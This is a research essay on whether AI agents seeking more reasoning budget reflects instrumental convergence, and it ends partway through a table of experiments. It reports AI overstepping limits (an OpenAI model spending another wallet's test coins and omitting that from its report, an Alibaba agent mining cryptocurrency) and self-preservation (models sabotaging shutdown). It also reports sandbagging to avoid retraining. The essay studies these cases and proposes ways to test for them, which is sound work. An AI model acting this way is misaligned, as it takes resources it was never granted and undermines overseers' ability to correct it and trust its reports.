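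The extra time would have served the assigned task by letting the experiment finish, but it would not have given the model more time to think. Whether extending the limit was sensible depends on what the extra time would have cost Sakana, and nothing suggests the system had that information. The episode is therefore weak evidence of a general instrumental drive.

### Spending test funds without permission

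A 2026 incident at OpenAI is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about permission. On June 26, an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for cryptocurrency trading as a training task. The task required it to publish programs on Sepolia, a network where developers test software for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Publishing there requires a fee in test coins that have no monetary value.

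OpenAI gave the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any wallet it might find, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), which describes the company's report. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* explains that the model first tried the usual sources of free test coins, which failed. It then searched for other wallets it could open, checked 362 addresses and used one with enough for the fee.

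The model's reasoning log includes the question of whether this was ethical, followed by the conclusion that the funds were as good as abandoned because the means of access were public and the coins were worthless. Its final report listed the task as complete and omitted the source of the money. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on September 25.

This closely resembles the usual pattern in *Instrumental Choices*, in which the agent tries the permitted route, fails, and takes what it needs without permission. The money clearly served the assigned task. The published accounts don't mention any attempt to take more than the fee or to keep access for later, which an agent that wanted resources beyond the task might have tried. However, this restraint is weak evidence because the coins were worthless, so the agent had little to gain by taking more.

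Task competence doesn't describe the behaviour well either, if it includes doing what the user wanted. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reports that the assignment allowed the model to publish new programs if it couldn't find existing ones. The assignment didn't allow it to pay for them with someone else's funds. A competent and obedient agent would have reported that it needed a funded wallet. The model instead weighed the likely harm, found none and treated the lack of permission as unimportant. An agent that reasoned this way about a reasoning budget might decide that another 50,000 tokens cost too little for anyone to mind.

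The incident also happened during training, so reward hacking may have contributed, but the press accounts don't explain how OpenAI scored the task.

### Resources the task did not need

In the cases so far, agents took resources to finish their work. A general drive to acquire resources would be easier to recognise if an agent took resources its work didn't require. Two incidents look a little like this.

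The milder case involved Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor. He had allowed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to buy credits automatically in $5 instalments and had never set a maximum. He writes in *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) that he asked Codex to revive an ambitious project and then went abroad for two weeks. The agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data repeatedly. It sometimes bought credits more than 20 times in a day, spending just under $500 in total.

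Most of those tokens apparently didn't help the project. But each purchase went through automatically, so no limit blocked the agent and it didn't have to ask for or take anything. Nothing in the story suggests that the agent was trying to obtain tokens. Its behaviour looks more like that of the models Dai and Fan saw recounting the same list until their budget ran out. Codex said it had taken the prompt too literally, which is plausible but weak evidence, since models often explain their behaviour inaccurately.

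The more serious incident involved ROME, an agent that a team associated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained to write software and use tools. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service detected suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but the times of the alerts matched episodes in its training records in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer. It had also used some of the graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from training.

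According to the team, none of this was requested in the prompts or required for the tasks. That makes ROME the hardest of these incidents to explain as task competence. The alerts recurred across several training runs, so they probably didn't come from a single episode, although the team doesn't say how many episodes involved mining.

The incident still doesn't fit well with a general drive to think more, because the agent already had access to powerful processors and used them for mining instead. Mining turns computing power into money, so it fits better with a general drive to acquire resources, provided the agent had some use for the money. The team doesn't say who would have received the proceeds or whether the agent ever tried to spend them. It calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but an action is instrumental only if it serves some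 goal, and the team identifies none.

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests two explanations for the mining. One is that mining was a way to earn a higher reward in training, but the team doesn't mention any such reward in its description of the incident. The other is that ROME had learned about automated mining from its training data and might have been reproducing a familiar sequence of commands. A third possibility is that something in the files it was working on prompted the mining. The team took that kind of influence seriously enough to later build tests with malicious files hidden in software projects, but it doesn't report finding any such influence in these episodes.

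The team's account of the incident doesn't include the agent's messages from just before it began mining, which would help to separate these explanations. If the agent had written that it needed funds for later tasks, ROME would be a striking example of general resource acquisition. If it had copied commands from a file, the incident would be a security problem with little bearing on agents' goals.

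## Is wanting more budget for one task already instrumental convergence?

In most of these cases, the agents took resources to finish a job someone had given them. Some researchers call this instrumental convergence, because the agents saw that a resource would help and went after it. Others reserve the term for a lasting tendency to seek resources whatever the job. The two sides have argued this most fully about experiments in which language models interfered with their own shutdown. The argument also matters for reasoning budgets, since Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures* lists the pressure to increase one's own capabilities alongside the pressure to avoid shutdown.

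### Models that resisted shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. The rates varied greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt.

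Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was partway through a set of maths problems when it was told that requesting the next problem would shut it down before it could submit its answers. The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
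| Explicit priority for shutdown over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same priority, with the model to be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions.

The 7% figure overstates the model's defiance because DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Often the model only tried to submit its answers early or save its work. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

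### The narrow reading

DeepMind concluded that Gemini was trying to finish the task its user had set, and that unclear instructions had left it unsure which instruction took priority. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, the model has a reason to prevent shutdown as long as shutdown would stop it from finishing its current task. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override it.

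On this reading, narrow convergence and instruction following explain all of DeepMind's results. A weak general tendency might also exist, but the results would look almost the same with or without it, so they are little evidence for or against it. A strong general tendency fits the results poorly, because it should have shown up when the model learned that it would be wiped, or when it had finished its task and had nothing left to protect except itself.

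Later work on methods supports this caution. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) warns that conflicting directives can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is an artefact of the test. *Model Incrimination* (2026) argues that a worrying action alone can't establish misalignment, because confusion can cause it too.

Palisade mostly agrees about the motive. One of its authors later wrote that the resistance comes in large part from something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade had never attributed it to a general wish to survive. The remaining dispute is about what such a drive implies.

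### The broad reading

A critic in the same comments replied that the theory describes exactly this reasoning. A goal is instrumentally convergent if it helps with many tasks in many circumstances. An agent pursues it because it notices that the goal helps with the current task, so nothing has to carry over between tasks. A system with a new goal in every session would rediscover the same useful means each time and would look, from outside, much like a system with a permanent drive.

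On this reading, the behaviour will spread without any new motive. The agent only has to think harder, notice that the same means serve more tasks in more circumstances, and act on that. The critic expects reinforcement learning on long tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. Arbital makes a related point about chess, where two powerful engines are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks lead them to different solutions. If agents are similar, they should converge more as they get better at choosing means.

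The critic was also unimpressed by the perfect compliance, because a model can have reasons for staying on and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers can forbid one unwanted shortcut, but the critic doubted that they could keep doing this for every shortcut a more capable agent might find.

The broad reading is closer to the original theory than the narrow one. Bostrom's thesis requires only that agents with many different goals find the same means useful. Similarly, the passengers in Arbital's aeroplane example don't need a permanent urge to buy tickets.

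### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept that the model reasoned, roughly, "if I am shut down, I can't finish", but they disagree about whether it matters that the goal came from the prompt. The DeepMind researcher thinks it matters a great deal, because a developer who can set the goal in a prompt can also add constraints that outrank it. Such a system would be "a powerful and dangerous tool", whereas one with its own goals across many contexts would be "a dangerous agent in its own right". The critic considers the source of the goal secondary, because the same means help with almost any goal. On this view, changing the goal every session gives little protection unless the new goal directly conflicts with those means.

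Participants on both sides doubted that a general instruction, such as "your real goal is to obey the user's intent", would have stopped the shutdown resistance. One thought the instruction has to name the unwanted behaviour. Another thought the model would be willing to obey but couldn't tell what the user wanted in such a strange situation. For a reasoning budget, "stop at 200,000 tokens, even if tests still fail" leaves much less room for error than "use a sensible amount."

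### Three claims about one request

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates claims that are often merged in discussions of the theory. Bostrom's thesis goes from the claim that certain means would help with many goals to the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad thinks the second claim needs its own argument, because agents can have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue such means far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

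A similar division works for the coding agent that asks for another 50,000 tokens to repair the billing program. Its request might support any of these claims:

- The agent sees that more thinking would help with this repair.
- It would seek more thinking under many different goals.
- It would put more thinking above a limit set by someone else.

The request alone doesn't show even that the agent is asking because more tokens would help with this repair, since it could send the same message out of habit. If it asks only when the extra tokens would help enough to justify using them, it is probably responding to their usefulness.

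To learn whether the agent seeks more thinking under many goals, the engineer would have to give it other tasks, such as a translation, a spreadsheet and a literature search. If it asks for more budget in all of them, it may have worked out each time that more tokens would help, as the critic expects, or it may have a general tendency to seek more thinking. As with the two agents repairing the billing program, the difference would show only on tasks where the extra thinking isn't worthwhile. An agent with the general tendency would sometimes ask for more budget there, while one that decides case by case wouldn't, assuming it judges the tasks correctly.

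Requests for more budget will become more common if engineers assign longer jobs, if tokens get cheaper, or if new models make better use of tokens, as AISI has found they do. The critic's prediction that the behaviour will spread could therefore come true even if no model ever developed a general pull.

The claim about limits applies only when the engineer says no. The agent puts the limit first if it accepts the refusal and hands over the repair with a note about the two failing tests, but it puts the repair first if it understands the limit and edits the configuration file anyway. DeepMind's results show how much it matters whether the agent understood the limit. An agent that edits the file after reading "stop at 200,000 tokens, even if tests still fail" has clearly overridden the engineer. Without that instruction, it may have thought that finishing the repair was more important to the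 company than the cap.

An unauthorised edit would still reveal little about how far the agent would go. It would show that the agent was willing to spend a dollar of the company's money against the engineer's wishes, which is far less serious than the catastrophic pursuit of power that Thorstad has in mind.

### Which observations bear on which claim

Most of the evidence so far supports only one or two of these claims, and much of it concerns resources other than thinking.

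| Observation | Sees that the resource helps | Seeks it under many goals | Puts it above a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 never used Ramp's request tool | Some evidence against | Evidence against a strong pull | No evidence |
| Three of four models almost never chose an extra planning step | Little evidence | Evidence against a strong pull | No evidence |
| Agents took permitted credits, quota or time in 17 runs when useful and in 1 when useless | Evidence for | Fits rediscovery better than a general pull | No evidence |
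| Agents sometimes broke the rules when the official route was blocked | Evidence for | Some evidence for rediscovery, across several jobs | Evidence for, in a minority of runs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown after finishing its task | No evidence | Evidence against a strong wish to keep running | No evidence |
| Some models sabotaged shutdown despite an explicit ban | Evidence for | Little evidence | Evidence for |

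The permitted but useless resources in *Instrumental Choices* are a better test of a general instrumental drive than the DeepMind model's shutdown after its task. The DeepMind model was instructed to shut down, so its tendency to obey could have outweighed a weaker tendency to keep running. The agents in *Instrumental Choices* had no instruction to avoid the permitted resources, yet they almost always left the useless ones alone.

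### Why a thousand runs of one task are not enough

DeepMind's sample was large for the question it asked. After 1,000 compliant episodes in a row, the 95% upper bound on the rate of non-compliance is about 0.3%, but only for one model with one prompt and one kind of task. The same limit applies when a model resists. If it sabotages shutdown in 970 of 1,000 maths sessions, we still know little about what it would do while translating a novel.

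A short calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose an agent asks for more budget at a different rate on each kind of task, and an experimenter wants to know the average rate over all kinds. If the experimenter picks G kinds at random and runs n episodes of each, the variance of the estimate is

τ²/G + w/(nG),

where τ² is the variance of the rates between kinds of task and w is the average variance of a single episode around its kind's rate. More episodes of the same kind shrink only the second term.

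Suppose the rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so τ² is 0.09 and w is 0.16. A thousand episodes of one task give an almost useless estimate, with a standard error of 0.30. Spreading those episodes over 40 kinds of task reduces the standard error to about 0.05.

Testing many models on one task doesn't establish instrumental convergence, since each model may behave differently on other tasks. Testing in new environments helps somewhat more. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *All Compute Is Food* (2026), an interview with Palisade's director Jeffrey Ladish, mentions shutdown resistance in both physical and digital environments. But instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals, so testing it requires varying the goals too.

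A supporter of the broad reading can object that the model's reasoning matters more than the range of tasks sampled. "If I am shut down, I can't finish" is valid for almost any unfinished task, so a model that reasons this way about maths has no reason to limit the argument to maths. The objection is fair if the written reasoning caused the behaviour. Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a model's written reasoning is worth reading on hard tasks, where the model needs it to reach an answer, but not on easy ones. In the shutdown study, his team used the written reasoning to form hypotheses, then checked them by changing the prompt. Those checks support the idea that the unfinished task caused the resistance, but they don't show that the model would apply the same reasoning elsewhere.

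The objection is also weaker for reasoning budget than for shutdown. Almost every unfinished task gives an agent a reason to keep running, but for many of them, more tokens would not help the agent finish. They would not have helped with most of the arithmetic problems that Oladri and colleagues' small model got wrong.

### Weak points in the narrow reading

Ambiguous instructions don't explain all of Palisade's results. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. That is surprising if the models were only trying to work out whose instructions took priority. Palisade researchers also report that the wording that ended resistance in DeepMind's test didn't end it in every model they tried, and that harder maths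 problems made almost no difference.

One commenter also thought the warning was clear enough, since someone taking a quiz who had agreed to give up the pen on request wouldn't normally hide it. A DeepMind researcher answered that an escape room is a better comparison, because a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle. Gemini often reasoned this way. In 89% of the episodes in which it failed to comply at once after the advance warning, its reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. But a coding agent could also treat its token limit as part of the puzzle, and knowing that the agent had misunderstood wouldn't help the engineer.

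A more serious difficulty is that an agent's determination to finish a task may come from training, even though the prompt names the task. The narrow reading is reassuring because it assumes that the prompt sets the goal and can also restrict it. An agent trained to have a strong tendency to finish whatever it starts would bring that tendency to every session and find new reasons to want more budget in each. It would want tokens only for the current task, but the same general motive would be behind every request. In the comments, a DeepMind researcher agreed that resistance would probably be stronger if the conflicting goal came from fine-tuning instead of the user's instructions.

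Training can also turn a means into an end. Thorstad cites an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) in which a simple agent learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that had always needed more tokens to finish its training tasks might likewise learn to collect tokens. Thorstad expects this to be much less likely in language models, which have learned from a vast range of text and can explain why collecting keys would be a mistake. His evidence includes the sensible answers GPT-4o gave when he described such strategies to it. This evidence is weak because a model can give a good answer and still act differently. For example, the OpenAI model that spent another wallet's test coins had considered whether doing so was ethical.

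### Weak points in the broad reading

A definition of instrumental convergence that covers the coding agent's request may cover nearly everything competent agents do. The agent also opens files, runs tests and asks questions because it expects these steps to help. If every useful step counts as instrumental convergence, the request can't help us distinguish it from task competence, since we would expect the request in either case. The critic nearly accepts this, saying that any other behaviour would have been surprising. The DeepMind researcher replied that someone who already expected instrumental convergence can reasonably go on expecting it, but hasn't received new evidence of a general disposition.

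The critic also expects capable agents to find useful means almost automatically, because an agent that didn't would perform badly on long tasks. Current agents sometimes do perform badly for this reason. Ramp's agent never asked for tokens that might have saved its runs, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half their money unspent even though their papers needed more work. The critic acknowledges that models don't yet do enough of this kind of reasoning. That may be right, and DeepMind's results can't refute it, because the models it tested are long outdated. But the prediction needs a rough threshold for how capable an agent must be before its failure to seek useful resources counts against the theory. Without one, supporters can count every case of resource-seeking as confirmation and dismiss every exception by saying the model was too weak.

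It is also hard to say how common shutdown resistance and similar behaviour are in ordinary use. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes the criticism that researchers find such cases by deliberately searching for them. A Palisade author says shutdown resistance appeared in roughly the second set-up they tried. That makes a long search less of a worry in this case, though other researchers can't easily check the claim.

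Finally, better reasoning won't always make an agent want more budget. A coding agent that thinks further ahead will notice more cases in which 50,000 tokens would finish a repair, but also more in which they would be wasted or in which ignoring the engineer's limit would lose the engineer's trust. Whether it wants more depends largely on how far ahead its goals extend. An agent that cares only about the present repair has no use for leftover tokens once the tests pass. But if it also cares about next month's repairs and can save tokens for them, the same ordinary reasoning gives it a motive to ask for more than it needs today.

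## Which tests would separate the explanations?

An agent that is saving tokens for next month's repairs can send the same request as an agent that needs the tokens today. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the circumstances and see how often each agent asks for more.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, explains why such changes are more informative than a single rate. A model that resists shutdown in a test may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found wording that could push a model into almost any behaviour. The rate of resistance could be the same in both cases. Adding and removing the threat of shutdown helps to distinguish them, because wording that works for any behaviour should also work without the threat. Similarly, if a coding agent asks for more budget in 30% of its runs, we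 can conclude little until we know whether the rate falls when more tokens can't help.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below assume that the agent knows its limit, the price of tokens and how to ask for more. The "trigger" is whatever sets off a trained habit, such as a counter showing few tokens left.

| Test | General pull | Task competence | Trained habit | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
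| More thinking can't help the task | Asks less, but still asks | Stops asking | Keeps asking if the trigger is there | Keeps asking if a person in the story would |
| The price of tokens rises | Pays more than the task justifies | Stops at the break-even price | Little change | Little change |
| More budget is on offer after the task is done | Accepts | Declines | Declines, unless the trigger is there | Declines, as most people would |
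| Budget is usable only on later, unrelated work | Asks | Doesn't ask | Asks if the trigger is there | Depends on how the offer is described |
| Finishing fast serves the goal best | Still asks sometimes | Doesn't ask | Asks if the trigger is there | Follows the custom of the trade |
| The engineer clearly refuses | Looks for another source, even when the task doesn't need one | Finds a permitted substitute or hands over what it has | Repeats the request | Reacts as its character would |
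| The agent gets a new role with the same payoffs | No change | No change | Little change | Changes |
| Extra tokens stop working | Stops asking | Stops asking | Keeps asking | Depends on the story |

The test of whether more thinking helps should use tasks that look alike. The two billing repairs are a suitable pair, since they differ mainly in whether the agent can run the failing tests. The experimenter can measure how much the extra tokens help by running many copies of the agent with and without them. The agent also needs a way to tell which repair it has, such as a readable error message, because without one even a competent agent would fail the test.

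Lack of skill can have the same effect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests what an agent can do, because an agent that keeps failing may be unable to pursue the goal rather than indifferent to it. An agent that judges runs as poorly as most of Ramp's controllers would ask for budget on both repairs, whatever its motives.

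Raising the price can separate a liking for tokens from a mistaken estimate of what they will achieve. In the repair where 50,000 more tokens raise the chance of success by 0.15 and success is worth $40, a competent agent should pay up to $6 for them. An agent that values those tokens at an extra $2 should pay up to $8. But so should an agent with no such liking that wrongly expects a gain of 0.20. If the experimenter doubles the value of the repair to $80, their limits become $12, $14 and $16. When interruptions are free, the highest price an agent will pay is

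C* = g × S + k,

where g is the gain in the chance of success that it expects, S is the value of success and k is what it would pay for the tokens apart from the task. By varying S and finding the highest accepted price each time, the experimenter can estimate g from the slope and k from the intercept. Task competence predicts that k is zero. A habit predicts that the price hardly matters. The method works only if the agent treats the company's money as a real cost, so the prompt should say that savings matter as well as repairs.

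Once all thirty tests pass, more tokens can't raise the chance of success, so an agent that accepts another 50,000 seems to value them for something else. Here too the agent needs to know the price, or it might accept them just to recheck the repair. An offer of tokens for later, unrelated work comes closest to testing the theory's claim that resources help with almost any goal. An agent might accept because it expects the company to want that later work done well, so the experimenter should tell the agent that later jobs have ample budgets of their own. This test would extend the comparison in *Instrumental Choices* from credits and quota to tokens.

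An experimenter who varies the agent's goals should include some that more thinking would harm. For example, an agent bidding in an auction that closes in a minute should act at once, so repeated requests for more thinking would suggest a standing drive to get more thinking time or a habit of asking for it.

An agent that asks for more tokens out of habit should repeat its request after a clear refusal, while one that wants them as a means to an end should look for a substitute. Either task competence or a general drive to get resources could explain that search, so the experimenter should also refuse requests on tasks where more thinking can't help. On those tasks, only a general drive gives the agent a reason to keep looking.

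Rewording the agent's role is the main test for imitation. The experimenter changes only the description of the agent, for instance from a contractor with a Friday deadline to a veteran known for meeting budgets, and keeps the code, the budget, the price and the value of the repair the same. The new description can accidentally change the payoffs, because a veteran might want to protect a reputation for thrift. The experimenter should therefore state in both prompts that nobody will judge the agent by how much budget it requests.

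*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a further check, in which researchers describe an experiment to language models from other developers before running it and ask how a person in the agent's position would respond. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about trauma and lower again after a relaxation text. Three models predicted the direction and size of both changes, so the study can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of familiar text. The same check on budget requests would show which conditions have a familiar human response that the agent could be imitating. If the forecasts match the agent's behaviour, imitation remains a possible explanation, but so does competence, because competent people also ask for more time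 when it would help.

### Outcome devaluation

Animal psychologists have long had to distinguish habits from actions aimed at a result. A rat may press a lever that delivers food because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever triggers the press. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and others tested which explanation was right by making the food worthless to the rat after it had learned to press. The rat should then stop if it was pressing to get the food, and carry on if it was pressing from habit.

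*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward and then received the reward together with a drug that made them nauseous. Once they had learned to dislike the reward, Adams returned them to the lever but gave no rewards, so that they couldn't learn anything new about pressing during the test. Animals with moderate training pressed less. In a comparison of rats trained with 100 or 500 rewarded presses, those trained with 500 pressed just as much whether or not the food had lost its value.

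*Predictive representations* (2024) gives the usual formal account, in which a "model-based" system controls goal-directed actions and a "model-free" system controls habits. Applied to a request for budget, a model-based agent works out the value of asking from the results it expects:

Q(ask) = Σₒ P(o | ask) × V(o),

where P(o | ask) is the probability of result o after a request and V(o) is the current value of that result. If V falls, Q falls at once. A model-free agent stores a single value for asking and adjusts it only after a reward r arrives:

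Q(ask) ← Q(ask) + α(r − Q(ask)),

where α sets the speed of learning. News that the tokens are worthless doesn't change this stored value until the agent asks again and gets a poor result. That is why Adams withheld rewards during the test.

The experimenter could first give the coding agent repairs in which extensions help, then announce that extra tokens will now arrive only after a run ends and will expire immediately. If an extension still costs $1, a request that was worth $5 now loses $1. The experimenter counts any further requests but doesn't answer them. A competent agent should stop asking, while an agent that asks out of habit should continue whenever its token counter runs low.

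An agent with a general pull should also stop, since expired tokens can't support any thinking. To separate a general pull from competence, the experimenter has to devalue the repair but not the tokens. Suppose the engineer announces that the company has dropped the billing program, but extra tokens still work and the agent may keep them. Of the two, only the agent that seeks thinking capacity for many purposes still has a use for them.

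*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a second test that Balleine and Dickinson used, called contingency degradation. They gave an animal the same food whether or not it pressed a lever, and it pressed less. An engineer could similarly top up the agent's budget automatically and make clear that requests add nothing. An agent that asks in order to get tokens should then stop asking, even though the tokens are as valuable as before.

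Both tests can go wrong if the subject doesn't take in the change. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when less hungry. An agent may likewise read a notice that tokens are useless and not connect it with its next request. To check for this, the experimenter could give some copies of the agent a useless extension before the test and compare them with copies that only read the notice.

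Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, found that a weak devaluation can make people's deliberate behaviour look like habit. In earlier studies, participants pressed keys to earn snacks, ate one snack until they were full, and often went on earning it. Some researchers concluded that the participants had formed habits after a single day of training. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead and turned one of the rewards into a loss. About two-thirds of their 107 participants then adjusted their responses well, and most of the others adjusted somewhat. People who still liked the devalued reward, or had misunderstood the instructions, were more likely to keep pressing.

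Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that people in the snack studies may have persisted partly because they could take the food home and eat it later. They also cite smokers who went on earning cigarettes after smoking their fill because they knew they would want them again. An agent that could save its tokens might likewise keep requesting them for later use, and an experimenter who overlooked this would mistake a general pull toward tokens for a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend checking that the reward lost its value for each participant, not just on average. After each run, the experimenter could ask the agent what the extra tokens would have done, and separately analyse the runs in which it answered wrongly.

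Long training doesn't reliably create habits. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues describe five failed attempts to produce them in people. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that rats' goal-directed control seemed to grow with training when rewards depended on the number of presses (*Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*). So it isn't safe to assume that a heavily trained agent asks for more reasoning budget out of habit. Some experiments have found habits in people only when participants had to respond quickly. The nearest equivalent for a language model might be to run the test at a low effort setting, which leaves little room to think before asking.

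Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment on language-model agents to compare two theories of compulsive behaviour. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, devalue the reward, and test both without feedback. As a control, a "told copy" would receive the training history as text but no training. If the told copy behaves like the trained ones, reading about the training was enough to produce the behaviour, and the experiment hasn't shown that training created a habit. The experimenter first has to check, on another task, that the told copy can use such a description.

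### Designing tests that reveal motives

A test that makes the right comparison can still give a misleading result if it is poorly designed. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* sets out five principles that Gerson and Aditya drew from building more than 20 test environments. The behaviour should have several plausible causes and shouldn't follow obviously from the model's training. The user's wishes should be clear. The setting should resemble a situation that could really occur and shouldn't nudge the model toward the behaviour.

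Gerson and Aditya illustrate why a test should make the developers' wishes clear with an experiment in which DeepSeek R1 had to answer arithmetic questions. R1 read in a file that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would be retrained to remove knowledge. It could score close to 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less, which looked like an attempt to avoid retraining. Its reasoning suggested that it was often trying to follow instructions instead. It had also read that the developers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, and it often took this as an instruction to score low. When Gerson and Aditya edited the file in two different ways, the share of runs with these low scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to R1's ordinary error rate. Similar changes reduced the share for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero.

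Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion entirely explained the low scores. The evidence is good but imperfect, because their edits also made the threat less prominent. One version labelled it as a note for developers that models should ignore, and the other moved it to a list of past changes. A model that was trying to avoid retraining might also have responded less after reading that it should ignore the threat. A budget test could have the same problem if removing the benefit of extra tokens also made the request tool less noticeable.

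Under these principles, the prompt in a budget test should specify whether the agent may ask for more, who will answer, and that handing over unfinished work is acceptable. Clear priorities ended Gemini's resistance to shutdown, and they could also end requests that came from a wish to obey. The prompt shouldn't include "request more budget if you need time to think", because that suggests both the action and a reason for it. A request form like those companies already use would be more realistic than an unfamiliar tool.

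*Model Incrimination*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, sets out a two-step procedure for this kind of work. Researchers read the model's written reasoning for possible motives, then change the environment to test them. Nobody knows the true motive, so the paper's standard of proof is agreement between independent experiments. Using six environments, it finds that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, takes shortcuts because of a real disposition toward less effort. It also finds that frontier models cheat strategically to raise their scores, while weaker models don't.

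Kimi's preference for less effort is nearly the opposite of a general drive to think more. It also complicates the tests, because an agent that dislikes effort may not ask for more budget even when more would help. To allow for this, an experimenter could include a condition in which extra tokens reduce the agent's work, for example by running an automatic search. Strategic cheating suggests that a capable model's requests might depend on the scoring rule, so an experimenter should also vary whether having a request pending exempts the agent from a penalty for failure.

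*Propensity Inference* applies the method on a much larger scale. Järviniemi and colleagues tested 23 models in 11 simulated environments and collected 628,653 samples. In one environment, an assistant could fail to send an email a user had requested. In another, it could hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the AI. The researchers varied 12 factors independently. Six were "strategic" factors that instrumental convergence suggests should matter, such as a conflict between the AI's goals and the company's, human oversight, and whether a forbidden action would work. The other six included instructions to act independently, irrelevant filler text, and the date.

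To estimate the effect of each factor, they fitted a logistic model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where p is the probability of an unsanctioned action, b is a baseline for the model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor. The two groups of factors explained behaviour about equally well. For most of the 17 models with usable data, the strategic factors accounted for 30% to 70% of what the model explained. Their share showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Giving the AI a goal, or a conflict with human goals, was among the strongest influences. When either had a large effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time.

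Models were only slightly more likely to take a forbidden action when it would achieve its purpose, the factor closest to the budget tests. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that the consequences of an action did not mainly drive the models. But they often used only a subtle detail to signal whether an action would work, while they described goal conflicts over several paragraphs, and they don't know what the models believed about either. A budget test should therefore state the effect of extra tokens as prominently as the price and the role.

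Järviniemi and colleagues also say that their results don't directly test instrumental convergence, because they had no explicit account of what each model believed and what outcome it was pursuing. The table of predictions has the same weakness unless the experimenter checks what the agent believes about its budget.

Their study also shows how an experimenter can create an effect by accident. Early versions of their environments produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so they had to change the environments until some appeared. Someone studying budget requests would be tempted to do the same if she started from Ramp's agent, which never asked. If she rewrote the prompt until the agent often asked for useful tokens, then made the tokens useless, the request rate might fall. Some of that fall could be regression to the mean, because she chose a prompt that happened to produce many requests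 when the tokens were useful. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their changes on randomly chosen combinations of factors and models. She could do the same and then collect fresh data for the comparison.

### One experiment in detail

The most useful comparison varies two things at once. One is whether extra tokens can support any useful thinking, and the other is whether they are for the current repair or for no assigned task. Every agent gets the same kind of repair, two failing tests, a counter showing 10,000 tokens left, and a form for requesting 50,000 more at a price of $1. The form explains what the new tokens can do:

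- Useful for this repair: the agent can run the failing tests, and more thinking often leads to a fix.
- Useless for this repair: the tests depend on an unavailable payment service, and unused tokens expire.
- Useful, but for no assigned task: the tokens go into a reserve that the agent may later use for thinking about anything it likes.
- Useless, and for no assigned task: the tokens go into the same reserve but expire before the agent can use them.

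The request rates below are invented to show the pattern each explanation predicts. They allow for a 5% rate of mistaken requests. Under the imitation explanation, the higher figure is for an agent playing a contractor with a deadline, and the lower figure is for an agent playing a thrifty veteran.

| Extra tokens | General pull | Task competence | Trained habit | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
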